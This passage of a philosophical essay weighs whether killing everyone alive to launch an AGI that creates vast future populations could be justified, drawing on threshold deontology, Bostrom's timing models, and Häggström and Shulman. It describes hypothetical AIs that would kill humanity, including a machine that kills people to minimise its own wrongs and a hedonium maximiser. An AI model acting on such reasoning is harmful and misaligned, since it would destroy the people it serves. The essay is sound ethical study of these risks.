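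One reply is that a vague boundary can still separate clear cases. No single hair makes the difference between a bald man and a hairy one, yet some men are clearly bald. Ellis's argument casts doubt on any exact figure, but someone can be confident that two hostages are too few and a million are enough without being able to say which numbers in between are enough.

Absolutists also have to say where their prohibition begins. In *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, McMahan (2008) opposes torture but denies that the case against it can plausibly be absolutist. In remarks reported by the bioethics news site BioEdge, he points out that an absolutist has to say how much suffering counts as torture, and then maintain that not even preventing a billion murders could justify inflicting that much. This objection is weaker against an absolute ban on killing, because death does not come in degrees.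 It still applies to risks of death, since an absolutist who drives a car must decide how large a risk of killing someone violates the ban.

The objection also matters less for the button than in most cases, because the exact threshold would make no difference. A future of 10¹⁶ people contains 1.25 million new lives for every person killed. That is far above a threshold of 900, 1,000 or 2,000 if creating a life counts like saving one, but the new lives can't meet any of these thresholds if creating a life counts for nothing.

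A puzzle from Alexander bears on the button. Suppose an agent may kill an innocent person only if doing so saves at least 1,000 others, and 999 are in danger. The agent could put one more person in danger, reach the threshold, and then save all 1,000 by killing the innocent one. It seems absurd that this could make the killing permissible. The agent at the button creates all the stakes himself, since nobody's life depends on the killing until he decides to make it so. If his AGI would create slightly too few people to justify the deaths, he could redesign it to create more. Anyone who finds it absurd to reach the threshold by endangering a thousandth person has some reason to doubt that created lives should count toward it.

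### Thresholds that rest on respect

Alexander also complains that threshold deontology treats people as expendable resources once the numbers are high enough. Johnson tries to answer him with a case in which a bomb will kill 10,001 people. Somebody has hidden the detonator inside an innocent bystander's body, and Janik can stop the bomb only by killing the bystander. Johnson thinks Janik must do it, but that the constraint still applies to him. A wealthy woman who saves 10,000 people by giving away a small part of her fortune can be delighted, but if Janik were delighted, we would think something was wrong with him. He should hesitate, feel a kind of remorse suited to a tragic but necessary act, and try to honour the person he killed.

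Someone who pressed the button could hardly do any of this, since a human agent would die with the victims, as would everyone who might have mourned them. But Johnson's explanation of why there is a threshold is a larger problem for a defender of pressing. She thinks that the 10,001 people have dignity too, and that respecting them requires Janik to let their fate make a difference to what he does. The absolutist may claim to have considered them, but no number of them could change his mind. Her explanation therefore does not rely on welfare eventually outweighing dignity, which would be close to consequentialism.

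This bases thresholds on respect for persons, which gives very little support to killing people to bring about the successors. If Janik stands by, he fails to treat the lives of the 10,001 people who die as important enough. But an agent who leaves the button alone does not ignore the successors' dignity, because they never exist. So a threshold view can permit Janik to kill without permitting anyone to press the button, and respect for persons explains both the threshold and the difference between the cases.

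### The threshold in numbers

Suppose that killing is permissible when it does more good than saving 1,000 lives for each person killed. Killing eight billion people would then have to do more good than saving 8 × 10¹² lives. A future population of 10¹⁶ is 1,250 times that number, so it would meet the threshold if creating a life counts as much as saving one.

If only averted losses can justify killing, pressing the button does no good that counts. It could avert a loss only for someone who would live whether or not the agent pressed. Within human history, that means only the people alive now, and pressing kills them all. (An AGI that spread through space might rescue an alien civilization in trouble, but it might equally destroy one.) So if the ban on killing gives way only when the losses averted are a thousand times the losses caused, it still forbids pressing, however many successors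 there are.

A middle position gives each created life some fraction of the weight of a saved one. If *N* is the number of successors and *c* is that fraction, pressing passes the threshold when

*c* × *N* > 1,000 × 8,000,000,000.

The required fraction shrinks as the future population grows. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) gives estimates of humanity's future population from 10¹⁴, if people stay on Earth and last about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds settle the Milky Way. The table applies the threshold to those two figures and to three in between.

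| Successors | New lives per person killed | Least weight of a created life at which pressing passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 12,500 | 8 percent of a saved life |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.25 million | 1 part in 1,250 |
| 10¹⁸ | 125 million | 1 part in 125,000 |
| 10³⁰ | 1.25 × 10²⁰ | 1 part in 1.25 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10⁴⁵ | 1.25 × 10³⁵ | 1 part in 1.25 × 10³² |

A person who thinks that creating someone matters a thousandth as much as saving someone would therefore refuse to press the button for 10¹⁴ successors but agree to press it for 10¹⁶. Moore's remark about averting horrors seems to allow some such discount, since he does not say that making people well off counts for nothing. But a discount on its own would only raise the number of successors required, however small the fraction, as long as it is fixed and above zero.

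Changing the formula for the threshold has a similar effect. In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, Zamir and Medina propose expressing constraints as mathematical functions, which need not be simple multiples. If the good required rose with the square of the number killed, eight billion deaths would require 6.4 × 10²² lives instead of 8 × 10¹². A future population of 10¹⁶ would then be too small to meet the threshold, but one of 10³⁰ would still meet it.

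A limit on the total would do better. If all the new lives together could never count for more than saving a trillion lives, no future could justify eight billion killings. But a button that killed only 500 million people would need just half a trillion lives to justify it, so the agent could press that one. The limit would also need its own justification, and "a trillion" sounds even more arbitrary than Moore's threshold.

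These sums also illustrate a worry that sliding thresholds turn into consequentialism with a heavier weight on killing. An agent who counts each killing as 1,000 deaths and then does whatever has the best total behaves exactly like the threshold deontologist above. Someone who thinks the button is wrong however large the future population therefore needs more than a large multiplier.

### Adding up the claims of many people

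So far, we have assumed that small amounts of good to different people add up without limit. Scanlon's best-known example suggests that they do not. A man named Jones is trapped under electrical equipment in a television station, suffering painful shocks. A World Cup match has another hour to run, and freeing him before it ends would interrupt the broadcast. Many people think we should free him right away, however many viewers there are.

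The most extreme explanation of this is that numbers never matter. John Taurek argued that each person suffers only their own harm, so nobody suffers the combined harm of ten deaths. On his view, there is no more reason to save many people than to save one. The number of successors would then not count, but eight billion deaths would also be no worse than one.

Limited aggregation is more moderate, allowing claims to add up against a stronger claim only if each is close enough to it in strength. Enough people facing permanent paralysis might together outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with headaches could. People who give created lives a small weight can use this view to argue against pressing the button. Suppose the claim to come into existence has a thousandth of the strength of the claim not to die. If all claims simply add up, 10¹⁶ such claims justify pressing.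 Under limited aggregation, they are too weak to add up against a claim not to die, just as headaches are, so no number of them is enough.

But if possible people have claims at all, one could argue that each has a claim to decades of happy life, about as much as each present person stands to lose. Limited aggregation would then let the claims be added, and those of possible people would outweigh those of present people. So limited aggregation protects present people only if there is some reason to think that claims to exist are weak or absent.

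The usual objection to limited aggregation is that we can get from Jones to the viewers by small steps. It would be better to spare a large number of people a pain slightly milder than his, better still to spare a much larger number a pain slightly milder than that, and so on down to the annoyance of missing a match. If "better than" carries over from step to step, enough annoyed viewers are worse than Jones's agony. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, accepts this conclusion about which outcome is better but denies that it determines what we ought to do, because "ought to do this rather than that" does not carry over from step to step.

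He gives an example from Kamm. You ought to divert a train that would kill five people onto a track where it will kill one woman. You also ought to let the train kill the five rather than stop it by pushing someone in front of it, even if the person pushed would survive with terrible injuries. It seems to follow that you ought to divert the train onto the woman rather than push her in front of it. Yet pushing her would leave her alive, with a life barely worth living, and nobody would be worse off than if the train had killed her. So an agent can agree that a vast number of small benefits makes an outcome better and still refuse to impose a terrible loss on one person to bring that outcome about.

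### Do people who may never exist have claims?

On Scanlon's view, people who will exist in the future have claims on us now. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, adds that people who never come to exist presumably have none. The agent's choice therefore determines whether the successors have claims, because they will exist only if he presses the button.

The successors' claims can count against pressing the button but not in favour of it. Only people who exist under a principle can complain about it. If the agent follows a principle that forbids pressing, the successors never exist, so none of them can complain. If he follows a principle that permits it, everyone now alive loses their life and can complain about that. The successors have no need to complain about a principle that brought them into being, unless their lives turn out to be miserable.

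The same asymmetry can become dangerous if an agent tries to minimize its total violations of a constraint. D'Alessandro describes a machine that believes it is wrong to create people because their lives will contain suffering. It foresees that humans will use it to settle the galaxies, and it wants to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence. Painlessly killing about 10¹⁰ people now would be an easy way for it to avoid creating 10²³ or more later. A constraint against killing protects present people only if it forbids the machine to kill them even when doing so would reduce the total number of wrongs it commits.

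### The argument from high stakes

Greaves and MacAskill argue that people who reject consequentialism should still accept a duty to favour the long-term future. They say an agent ought to choose one of the best available options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious constraints stand in the way. They think the most important decisions people face today meet all these conditions, because so many future lives depend on those decisions. They mainly have in mind how to spend charitable money and which career to choose.

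The argument has some force within those limits. Almost nobody agrees with Kant that one may not lie to save a friend's life, and in wartime people accept that they may have to give up luxuries and risk their lives. But the first example involves a fairly minor constraint, and the second involves personal sacrifice. The argument does not extend to overriding a constraint against killing, and it is compatible with some acts, such as torture, being wrong whatever the stakes. One of its formal proofs begins by excluding every option that does net harm in the near future, which would exclude pressing the button.

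Greaves and MacAskill ask in a footnote whether their reasoning could have justified the guillotine if the French Revolution had good effects in the long run. They think not, because constraints as serious as the ban on killing are much more plausibly absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good. France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. The second reason is a good one against pressing the button if humanity could build a careful AGI later. If the alternative is an empty universe, there is no other way to achieve a similar good, and only the near-absolute constraint counts against pressing. Greaves and MacAskill do not say how close to absolute it is.

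They also reply to two objections to their conclusion that bear on the button. The first is that tiny benefits to many people should not be added up. They reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War would have made only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects, yet may have had a duty to fight. They concede that this differs from giving up the chance to save many identifiable people. Killing identifiable people differs from it even more. The second objection is that benefits cannot ground duties when the choice also determines who will exist. They reply that this would undermine the duty to fight climate change, since climate policy changes who is born. But, like Shiller's comparison with global warming, this example concerns which people should live in the future, not whether there should be any.

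Mogensen objects to the principle that the argument rests on. If "high stakes" means stakes high enough to outweigh constraints, the principle is trivially true. If it means that a lot of value is at stake, the Jones case is a counterexample, since any amount of value could be at stake if there were enough viewers.

In his main argument, a woman named Hiroko will have a blind child if she conceives now. If she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness makes a life go less well and accepts that it would be better for her to wait, but he denies that she has to. She may have a blind child rather than none, and she may have no child rather than a sighted one, so anyone who says that she may not choose the blind child over the sighted one must explain why. If she may make the worse choice once, he adds, she may presumably repeat it until the difference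 in value is as large as you like. One can doubt that last step, because a series of permissible choices may add up to something impermissible. If it holds, though, no amount of value of this kind creates a duty.

To explain how this could be so, Mogensen relies on much the same distinction as Pummer, between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. For example, a dangerous rescue can justify breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch, even though nobody is required to attempt the rescue. Mogensen suggests that the happiness of a new life can justify an act but cannot require it, and that the justification is stronger the better the life is.

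On Mogensen's view, as on Pummer's, the agent has no duty to press the button for the successors' sake, but Mogensen's view does much less to rule out pressing it. Mogensen allows that happy lives can justify the burdens a new child places on its siblings, so 10³⁰ happy lives might seem able to justify anything. This gap is not a fault in his argument, because he writes about duties to the future and does not discuss killing. Limited aggregation could close the gap if the reason to create a life is too weak to be added up against a death. Without some such restriction, his view might make pressing the button permissible, though not required.

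### When killing some people would save the rest

If humanity is about to die out and the agent can prevent it only by killing some innocent people, a threshold view can permit the killing even if it gives no weight to future lives. If the threshold is 1,000 lives saved for each person killed, the agent may kill almost eight million people to save the rest of the world's eight billion.

The people he kills would have died anyway, so each of them loses only the short time they had left. If he chooses them by lot, everyone alive goes from certain death to a 99.9 percent chance of survival, and it is hard to see how anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed this. By contrast, the button takes each present person from an ordinary chance of living on to none. An absolutist would have to refuse in both cases. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to use people might do the same if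 the plan needed the victims' bodies, while a follower of Taurek might toss a coin.

Counting the successors still changes how many people the agent may kill. Suppose that only 10,000 people can survive, and that their descendants will number 10¹⁶. If the agent counts only the lives he saves, he may kill fewer than ten people, but if he also counts the descendants fully, he may kill everyone else on Earth, since 10¹⁶ lives would justify ten trillion killings. Counting created lives therefore removes nearly all protection from the people alive today, even when the agent aims to save humanity.

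Killing the agent to stop him from pressing the button is a different case, because he is not innocent. McMahan thinks that even torture can be justified when it stops a wrongdoer from seriously harming innocent people, and this justification doesn't require that a thousand lives be at stake. If pressing the button were certain to kill everyone and there were no other way to stop the agent, killing him would be permissible on most views that allow any killing in defence of others. But in real decisions about AI, nobody can be certain that a particular project will kill everyone, and there are laws, regulators and many other ways to stop it.

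The hardest case for the view that only averted losses can justify killing is one in which nobody would otherwise die early. Suppose everyone has become infertile, and killing one innocent person would somehow restore fertility. Without the killing, the eight billion people alive will live out their lives and be the last. Since no life is in danger, on a strict reading of the view nothing counts in favor of the killing. Yet many people would hesitate to let humanity end for the sake of one person.

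They could explain this without granting the unborn any claims. Billions of living people would lose the chance to have children, and many would see the work they had hoped others would continue come to nothing. Added up across eight billion people, those losses might justify one death. Pressing the button would inflict the same losses on the same people and also kill them.

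## When the outcome is a gamble

If pressing the button might give present people far longer lives instead of killing them, an agent who cares only about them could have a reason to press it. How much risk their interests justify can partly be calculated. But the agent would also be risking the lives of people who have not agreed to it, and good odds may not excuse that.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

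Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares building it to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a slowly growing risk of death. With it, the patient may die on the table or gain many healthy years. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else is on course to die too, so leaving the button alone isn't safe for them either. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view throughout, which leaves out the future lives that *Astronomical Waste* was about.

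His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, he assumes medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, about 0.07 percent a year, people would live roughly 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

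Let x be the probability that launching kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. At a risk of exactly 97 percent, the average person can expect 42 more years instead of 40, although in 97 cases out of 100 nobody lives another day.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the highest tolerable risk would be 33 percent. The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader suggested that the treatment might go only to the world's 3,000 or so billionaires. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, which would justify almost no risk. Another reader pointed out that the worst outcome in the model is death, but an AI that obeyed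 a few powerful people might keep everyone else in inescapable servitude.

### Launching now or waiting

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's next model, each year before the launch about one person in 40 dies and safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and a year's work removes a tenth of it. Waiting a year raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, an improvement of one part in 40, but one person in 40 dies in that time. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, and Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of eight months.

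The same formula implies that, at this rate of progress, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, however high it started. A risk that starts at 50 percent would take a little over nine years to fall that far.

Bostrom then discounts future life by 3 percent a year, because people may care less about years that lie far ahead. He assumes life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. He also allows that extra years may matter less to someone who already has many, since few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. The table adds these assumptions one at a time, with safety work still removing a tenth of the risk each year.

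| What the model includes | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Also a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also life twice as good after success | None | 6.7 years |
| Also less value for each further year | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

If the choice is to build AGI now or never, discounting future years of life at 3 percent a year lowers the highest tolerable risk from 97 percent to 44 percent. At that rate, an expected 40 years of life is worth about 18 years today, and an expected 1,400 is worth about 33.

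Safety research may also progress unevenly. Researchers can learn much more once they have the system to study, so Bostrom expects rapid progress then, followed by a slowdown. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. If researchers can test the system during the pause, they should choose when to launch based on the results instead of fixing a date in advance. This counts against the button, because pressing it builds and releases an AGI in one step, leaving no pause when it would be most useful.

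People alive today could wait much longer for AGI if medicine were about to defeat ageing without it. Bostrom imagines becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense to launch AGI 50 years from now, since most people would still be alive to benefit. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and one reader thought this a glaring omission given how much else he models in detail.

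He also sets aside future generations and the moral status of digital minds, and says his analysis alone does not support any particular policy. A badly managed pause could drive research into secret or military projects, or require an oppressive system to enforce it.

The timing model leaves out future generations, and even a modest concern for them removes much of the case for haste. A reader reran the model assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best delay grew from eight months to 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 percent. People could still expect to live for another 1,008 years.

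Another reader objected that the same reasoning would have led every earlier generation to stake everything on a slim chance of immortality. In the simplest model, a chance of just over 3 percent is enough to justify the gamble. If the Romans had taken it, we would almost certainly not exist. On a strict person-affecting view, the Romans would have had no reason to care about that. Many people will take this as evidence that such a view can't be the whole of morality, and Bostrom agrees that it may be only one part of a more plausible view.

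### Killing 97 percent to benefit 3 percent

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader pointed out that the simplest model would then also favour killing 97 percent of people for certain to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each, since the average is again 42 years. Most people would find this deal horrifying. The reader added that the original gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because it will probably leave nobody, while the survivors of the mass killing could have descendants.

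Bostrom replied, in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that the model shows only that life expectancy goes up for any risk below 97 percent. It was not meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, and it doesn't account for how the benefits are distributed. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes are equally good by some measure. The killing would also leave people with extremely unequal lifespans, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

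So it would be unfair to quote 97 percent as a risk that Bostrom recommends. But the reader answered that launching at a large risk can also be optimal in the timing models. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work removes a twentieth of it each year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32 percent. A deal with the same expected number of deaths would kill about 2.6 billion people for certain.

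The appeal to equality does little to justify the gamble, since its bad outcome is equal only because everyone dies. The difference between killing people and allowing technology to progress matters more, but it does more to justify a government's decision not to restrain its researchers than the agent's decision to press the button, because if he presses it and the gamble fails, he has killed everyone.

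The earlier lottery, which killed some people to save the rest of humanity, seemed fair because everyone would otherwise have died almost immediately. But in the reader's deal, each person would otherwise live another 40 years.

### What a delay costs

Matthew Barnett has tried to estimate how many deaths a pause in AI development would cause. He supposes that AI has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone and that a ten-year pause would halve this risk. About 63 million people die each year now, and he expects the number to reach about 74 million in 2035, so he uses an average of 68 million. He concludes that if AI could have provided the medicine to save them all, the pause would cause about 680 million deaths. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would prevent 80 million expected deaths, less than an eighth as many. Even a two-year pause with the same effect on the risk would cause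 136 million deaths.

The easiest answer is to dispute the single percentage point. On these figures, a ten-year pause prevents as many deaths as it causes if it lowers the risk by 8.5 points. Someone who thinks the risk is 20 percent, and that a pause would halve it, can expect the pause to prevent 800 million deaths and cause 680 million. Barnett accepts that delay would be rational for someone who thinks extinction very likely.

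Even if new medicine takes years to reach patients, a ten-year pause would delay its arrival by ten years, so ten years' worth of people would still miss the cures. How much longer the cures would let them live matters more. If each of the 680 million gained only five years, the pause would lose 3.4 billion years of life. Preventing the 80 million expected deaths from extinction, at 40 years each, would save 3.2 billion, so the pause would lose only slightly more than it saved. Barnett's comparison therefore depends on medicine that greatly extends the lives of old people, as he acknowledges.

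His calculation also gives every death the same weight, whatever its cause. Anyone who thinks killing is harder to justify than letting die will see deaths from a failed launch as killings and give them more weight than deaths from disease during a pause. Barnett would reply that forcibly blocking a cure harms the people who needed it. That may be true of a government that bans AI research, but an agent who doesn't press his own button isn't blocking anyone else's work.

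The essayist Nicholas Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that extinction matters less than people think, because it is "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". He would build AGI even at a substantial risk of extinction, because he thinks everyone now alive will die anyway unless AGI prevents it. He adds that death can't matter to the dead, who no longer experience anything.

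The problem with this argument is that every murder only brings forward a death that would have happened anyway. If everyone died today, they would lose 40 years each on average. The timing of death would matter little if death were equally bad whenever it came, but then delaying it for 1,400 years would achieve little too. If extra years of life are worth gambling for, losing years must also be bad. One of Decker's readers made the related point that if the welfare of people alive now is the standard, bringing their deaths forward is "a really big deal".

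### The taxi and the bridge

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, offers a comparison very different from the surgery one. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car, so you obviously say no.

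Häggström compares the driver to the head of an AI company deciding whether to release a new model. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from the AI. The taxi ride endangers four people and the AI eight billion, and the driver at least asks permission. Häggström thinks all these differences call for more restraint with AI.

He is right that the odds are unknown and permission is missing. The larger stakes are a less clear reason for restraint, because the possible benefits are larger too. A taxi passenger with 40 years left who takes a 1 percent risk of death to save five minutes loses an expected 146 days of life. If superintelligence could cure ageing, someone who took the same risk for it would lose the same 146 days but gain more than 1,300 years. The taxi is therefore a good comparison for releasing a slightly better commercial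 product, but surgery is a better one for a system that would cure ageing.

Nobody can demand zero risk. Häggström would not object to a probability of 10⁻³⁰, since even crossing a street probably carries a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe. A one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he won't declare such a risk forbidden on that basis alone, because theorists still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He does not name his own limit but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that a system is safe enough before releasing it.

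In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines his "Faust parameter" as the highest risk of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says it might be as high as 2 percent. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would mean 160 million expected deaths in return for knowledge rather than longer lives. After some readers mistook the figure for his estimate of the actual danger, he gave a separate estimate of about 2 percent for the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central role in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity.

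The estimate is imprecise. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson jokes that he took the geometric mean of 50 percent, which his friends who worry about AI might consider sane, and 0.1 percent, which his other friends might. He has since become more worried. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book of that name, he says that governments need to approach AI more cautiously.

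Even a firm limit of 2 percent would be dangerous if it applied to each release separately. As Häggström points out, a company that accepts that risk for one model would presumably accept it for the next, and its competitors could do the same. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving ten releases is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent, and the chance of surviving 35 is less than half. The risk per release would have to be below 0.06 percent to keep the total over 35 releases to 2 percent.

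The risks of successive releases may not be independent. If the danger depends mainly on whether a particular training method produces hostile systems, surviving ten releases is some evidence that the eleventh will be safe. That evidence is weaker when each model is more powerful than the last. The agent presses only once, but if other people have buttons too, any limit on the total risk has to cover all the buttons.

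### Who would have to agree

Even if the odds are good, it may be wrong to risk people's lives without their informed consent. Doctors need it before they operate, but a patient can refuse surgery without affecting anyone else's treatment. Nobody can opt out of superintelligence, so if everyone had a veto, one refusal among eight billion people would stop the project. Häggström notes that the same rule would halt technological progress, since almost any large project affects someone who objects to it. But he also reports the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that anything less than a veto isn't really informed consent, because people still can't opt out.

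Häggström's alternative, in *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, is to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He wants elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He considers Bostrom's silence about consent shockingly elitist. When a reader raised a similar complaint under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that one can analyse a choice without settling who ought to make it. This is a fair defence of the paper, but the agent at the button does make the choice for everyone.

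A majority vote would still be a poor substitute for each person's consent. If 60 percent of people agreed to a 10 percent risk, the other 3.2 billion would face it against their will, and 320 million of them would die in expectation. Democracies expose dissenters to some risks, for instance by building roads, but those risks are far smaller. Refusing to launch would also harm some people, in a sense, because some who are already dying would gladly take the gamble. Yet they have no right to gamble with other people's lives, so it seems fair to put the greater burden of justification on those who want to launch.

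People's interests also differ with age. Suppose the risk from a launch is 20 percent now and will be 7 percent in ten years. A healthy 20-year-old and an 80-year-old would each have an 80 percent chance of surviving a launch now. The 20-year-old would have about a 92 percent chance of surviving both the wait and the later launch, but the 80-year-old would have only a 27 percent chance, assuming a life expectancy of eight more years and the same risk of death each year. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more reason to want an early launch, and that giving priority to the worst off would bring the best date forward.

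An agent might claim to know what people would say. Decker believes that everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström thinks that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, they would more likely find the question absurd than say even 1 percent. Neither offers a survey. A doctor may have to guess what an unconscious patient would want, because the patient can't answer and will die if the doctor waits. But most people alive today can answer, so an agent who is confident that they would agree has good reason to ask them first.

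### Does the ban on killing cover a risk?

If the constraint against killing covered only acts that were certain to kill, the agent could escape it by building a button with a 1 percent chance of sparing everyone, but if it covered every risk of death, it would forbid driving. Decker uses everyday risks like driving to argue that a deontologist can hardly oppose AGI without hypocrisy. He says that once people argue about which probabilities are too high, they have already accepted consequentialism.

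That last step doesn't follow, because someone can hold that nobody may expose others to more than a certain risk of death without their consent, even when doing so would have the best results. This is still a constraint, even though it sets a numerical threshold. Drivers also have a defence that the agent lacks, since they impose small risks on one another in a practice that benefits nearly all of them, while the agent, acting alone, imposes a large risk on everyone.

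One way to find the number is to apply threshold deontology to expected deaths, again requiring more than 1,000 lives saved for each person killed. If the button kills everyone with probability x and otherwise saves everyone from dying of old age, the agent may press it when

(1 − x) / x > 1,000,

so the risk must be below about 0.1 percent. Unlike the beneficiaries in the certain case, the people who might be saved are already alive, so even someone who gives no weight to creating new lives can count them.

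Counting years of life instead of lives raises the limit to about 3.3 percent. Failure takes 40 years from each person and success adds 1,360, so below that risk the expected gain is more than 1,000 times the expected loss. The choice between the two limits depends partly on whether dying at 80, when one could have lived to 1,400, is a terrible loss or only a missed benefit. Both limits are well below the 19 percent risk at which it was best to launch in Bostrom's timing model. They are also of little use to an agent who can't tell a risk of 0.1 percent from one of 10 percent.

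Unruh's account of the constraint may be even stricter. Because she considers each kind of harm separately, better medicine would not cancel the added risk of being killed by an AI, just as better care for patients did not justify the ambulance. If we treat all deaths as one kind of harm, the answer depends on the period we look at. With a 10 percent chance of failure and the death rates in Bostrom's model, pressing raises the average person's risk of dying this year from about 2.5 percent to 10 percent but lowers their risk of dying within 40 years from 63 percent to about 13 percent.

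Moving from the certain case to a gamble can therefore reverse a verdict. In the table's certain case, no one will live after the present people unless the agent presses. In its risky case, pressing now has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and leaving no successors, and waiting ten years would lower that chance to 7 percent. If nobody ever builds AGI, humanity stays on Earth.

| View | Certain case | Gamble now or never | Gamble now or in ten years |
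|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting view | Do not press | Press | Press now |
| Total view | Press | Press | Wait |
| Ban on killing unless it saves 1,000 present lives for each one taken | Do not press | Do not press | Wait, and for longer than ten years |

On the person-affecting view, pressing now gives each person an expected 1,120 years of life, compared with 1,023 if the agent waits and 40 if nobody builds AGI. On the total view, waiting raises the chance of a vast future from 80 to 93 percent and loses only ten years out of a billion. An agent who accepts the ban on killing would have to wait 17 years if he counts years of life, or 50 if he counts lives, by which time about seven in ten of the people he hoped to save would be dead.

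The total view favours waiting only because failure in this example leaves no future population. If the AI would instead build a civilization as good as the human one, waiting ten years would save about one billion present people in expectation but lose 10²² future lives, so the total view would again favour speed.

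## Why someone who counts only consequences might refuse

An agent who accepts the total view and recognizes no constraint on killing seems bound to press the button when the outcome is certain, because 10³⁰ happy lives far outweigh eight billion deaths. He could still have a reason to refuse if that comparison omits some bad consequences of pressing, or of being a person who would press.

### The gains from a truce

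Carl Shulman gave a practical reason in the discussion that Richard Ngo started. Utilitarians share the world with people who do not want to die for the sake of happier successors. If those people expect utilitarians to kill them at the first opportunity, they will fight, and both sides will lose what they could have gained by cooperating. Shulman therefore thought utilitarians should want to change their ideology and bind themselves in advance never to do such things to people with other moral views.

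*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) illustrates how much there is to gain by comparing three ways of dividing resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Humans could have everything, the digital minds could have everything, or the digital minds could have 99.99 percent and humans the rest. On the total view, the third division is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90 percent as good as keeping everything themselves, because with advanced technology even a ten-thousandth of the total would be an astronomical fortune.

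If the two sides fought with equal chances of taking everything, each could expect about half of what it wanted, so both would do much better with the split. A utilitarian who sees almost no value in a purely human future should reject the split only if more than 99.99 percent sure of winning.

The agent at the button, though, would gain nothing from a concession, because in the certain case his chance of getting everything is already 100 percent. Shulman and Bostrom recognize the difficulty. They think it is easy enough to describe a future in which both populations thrive, but harder to stop one from harming the other once it can. They also accept that if the super-beneficiaries already existed, a simple utilitarian would have to give them all resources and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful.

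### One galaxy out of billions

Shulman also thought it would be "ludicrously monomaniacal" not to leave existing people one galaxy out of billions, or even one solar system. He took the point from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which imagines an AI that turns the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and probably kills everyone in the process. Bostrom would prefer to set aside the Milky Way for humans and animals, which would still leave about a hundred billion galaxies for maximizing pleasure.

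Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects that the absolute loss would be enormous. The other galaxies are the same either way, so the choice affects only the Milky Way. In his illustration, the Milky Way could hold 10²⁴ thriving beings as a preserve, or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones if the AI converted it. He suggests that excusing this loss by pointing to the other galaxies may be like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but doubts that, if utilitarianism is the true morality, someone who chose the preserve could claim to give morality great weight.

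On the total view, Häggström is right. Even giving up Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01 percent would mean 10²⁶ fewer future lives out of 10³⁰, or more than 10¹⁶ for each person spared. But the fraction matters to someone who is still bargaining, because it determines how sure of winning he must be before refusing to share. If peace requires giving up one galaxy in a hundred billion, he should give it up unless his chance of losing is below one in a hundred billion.

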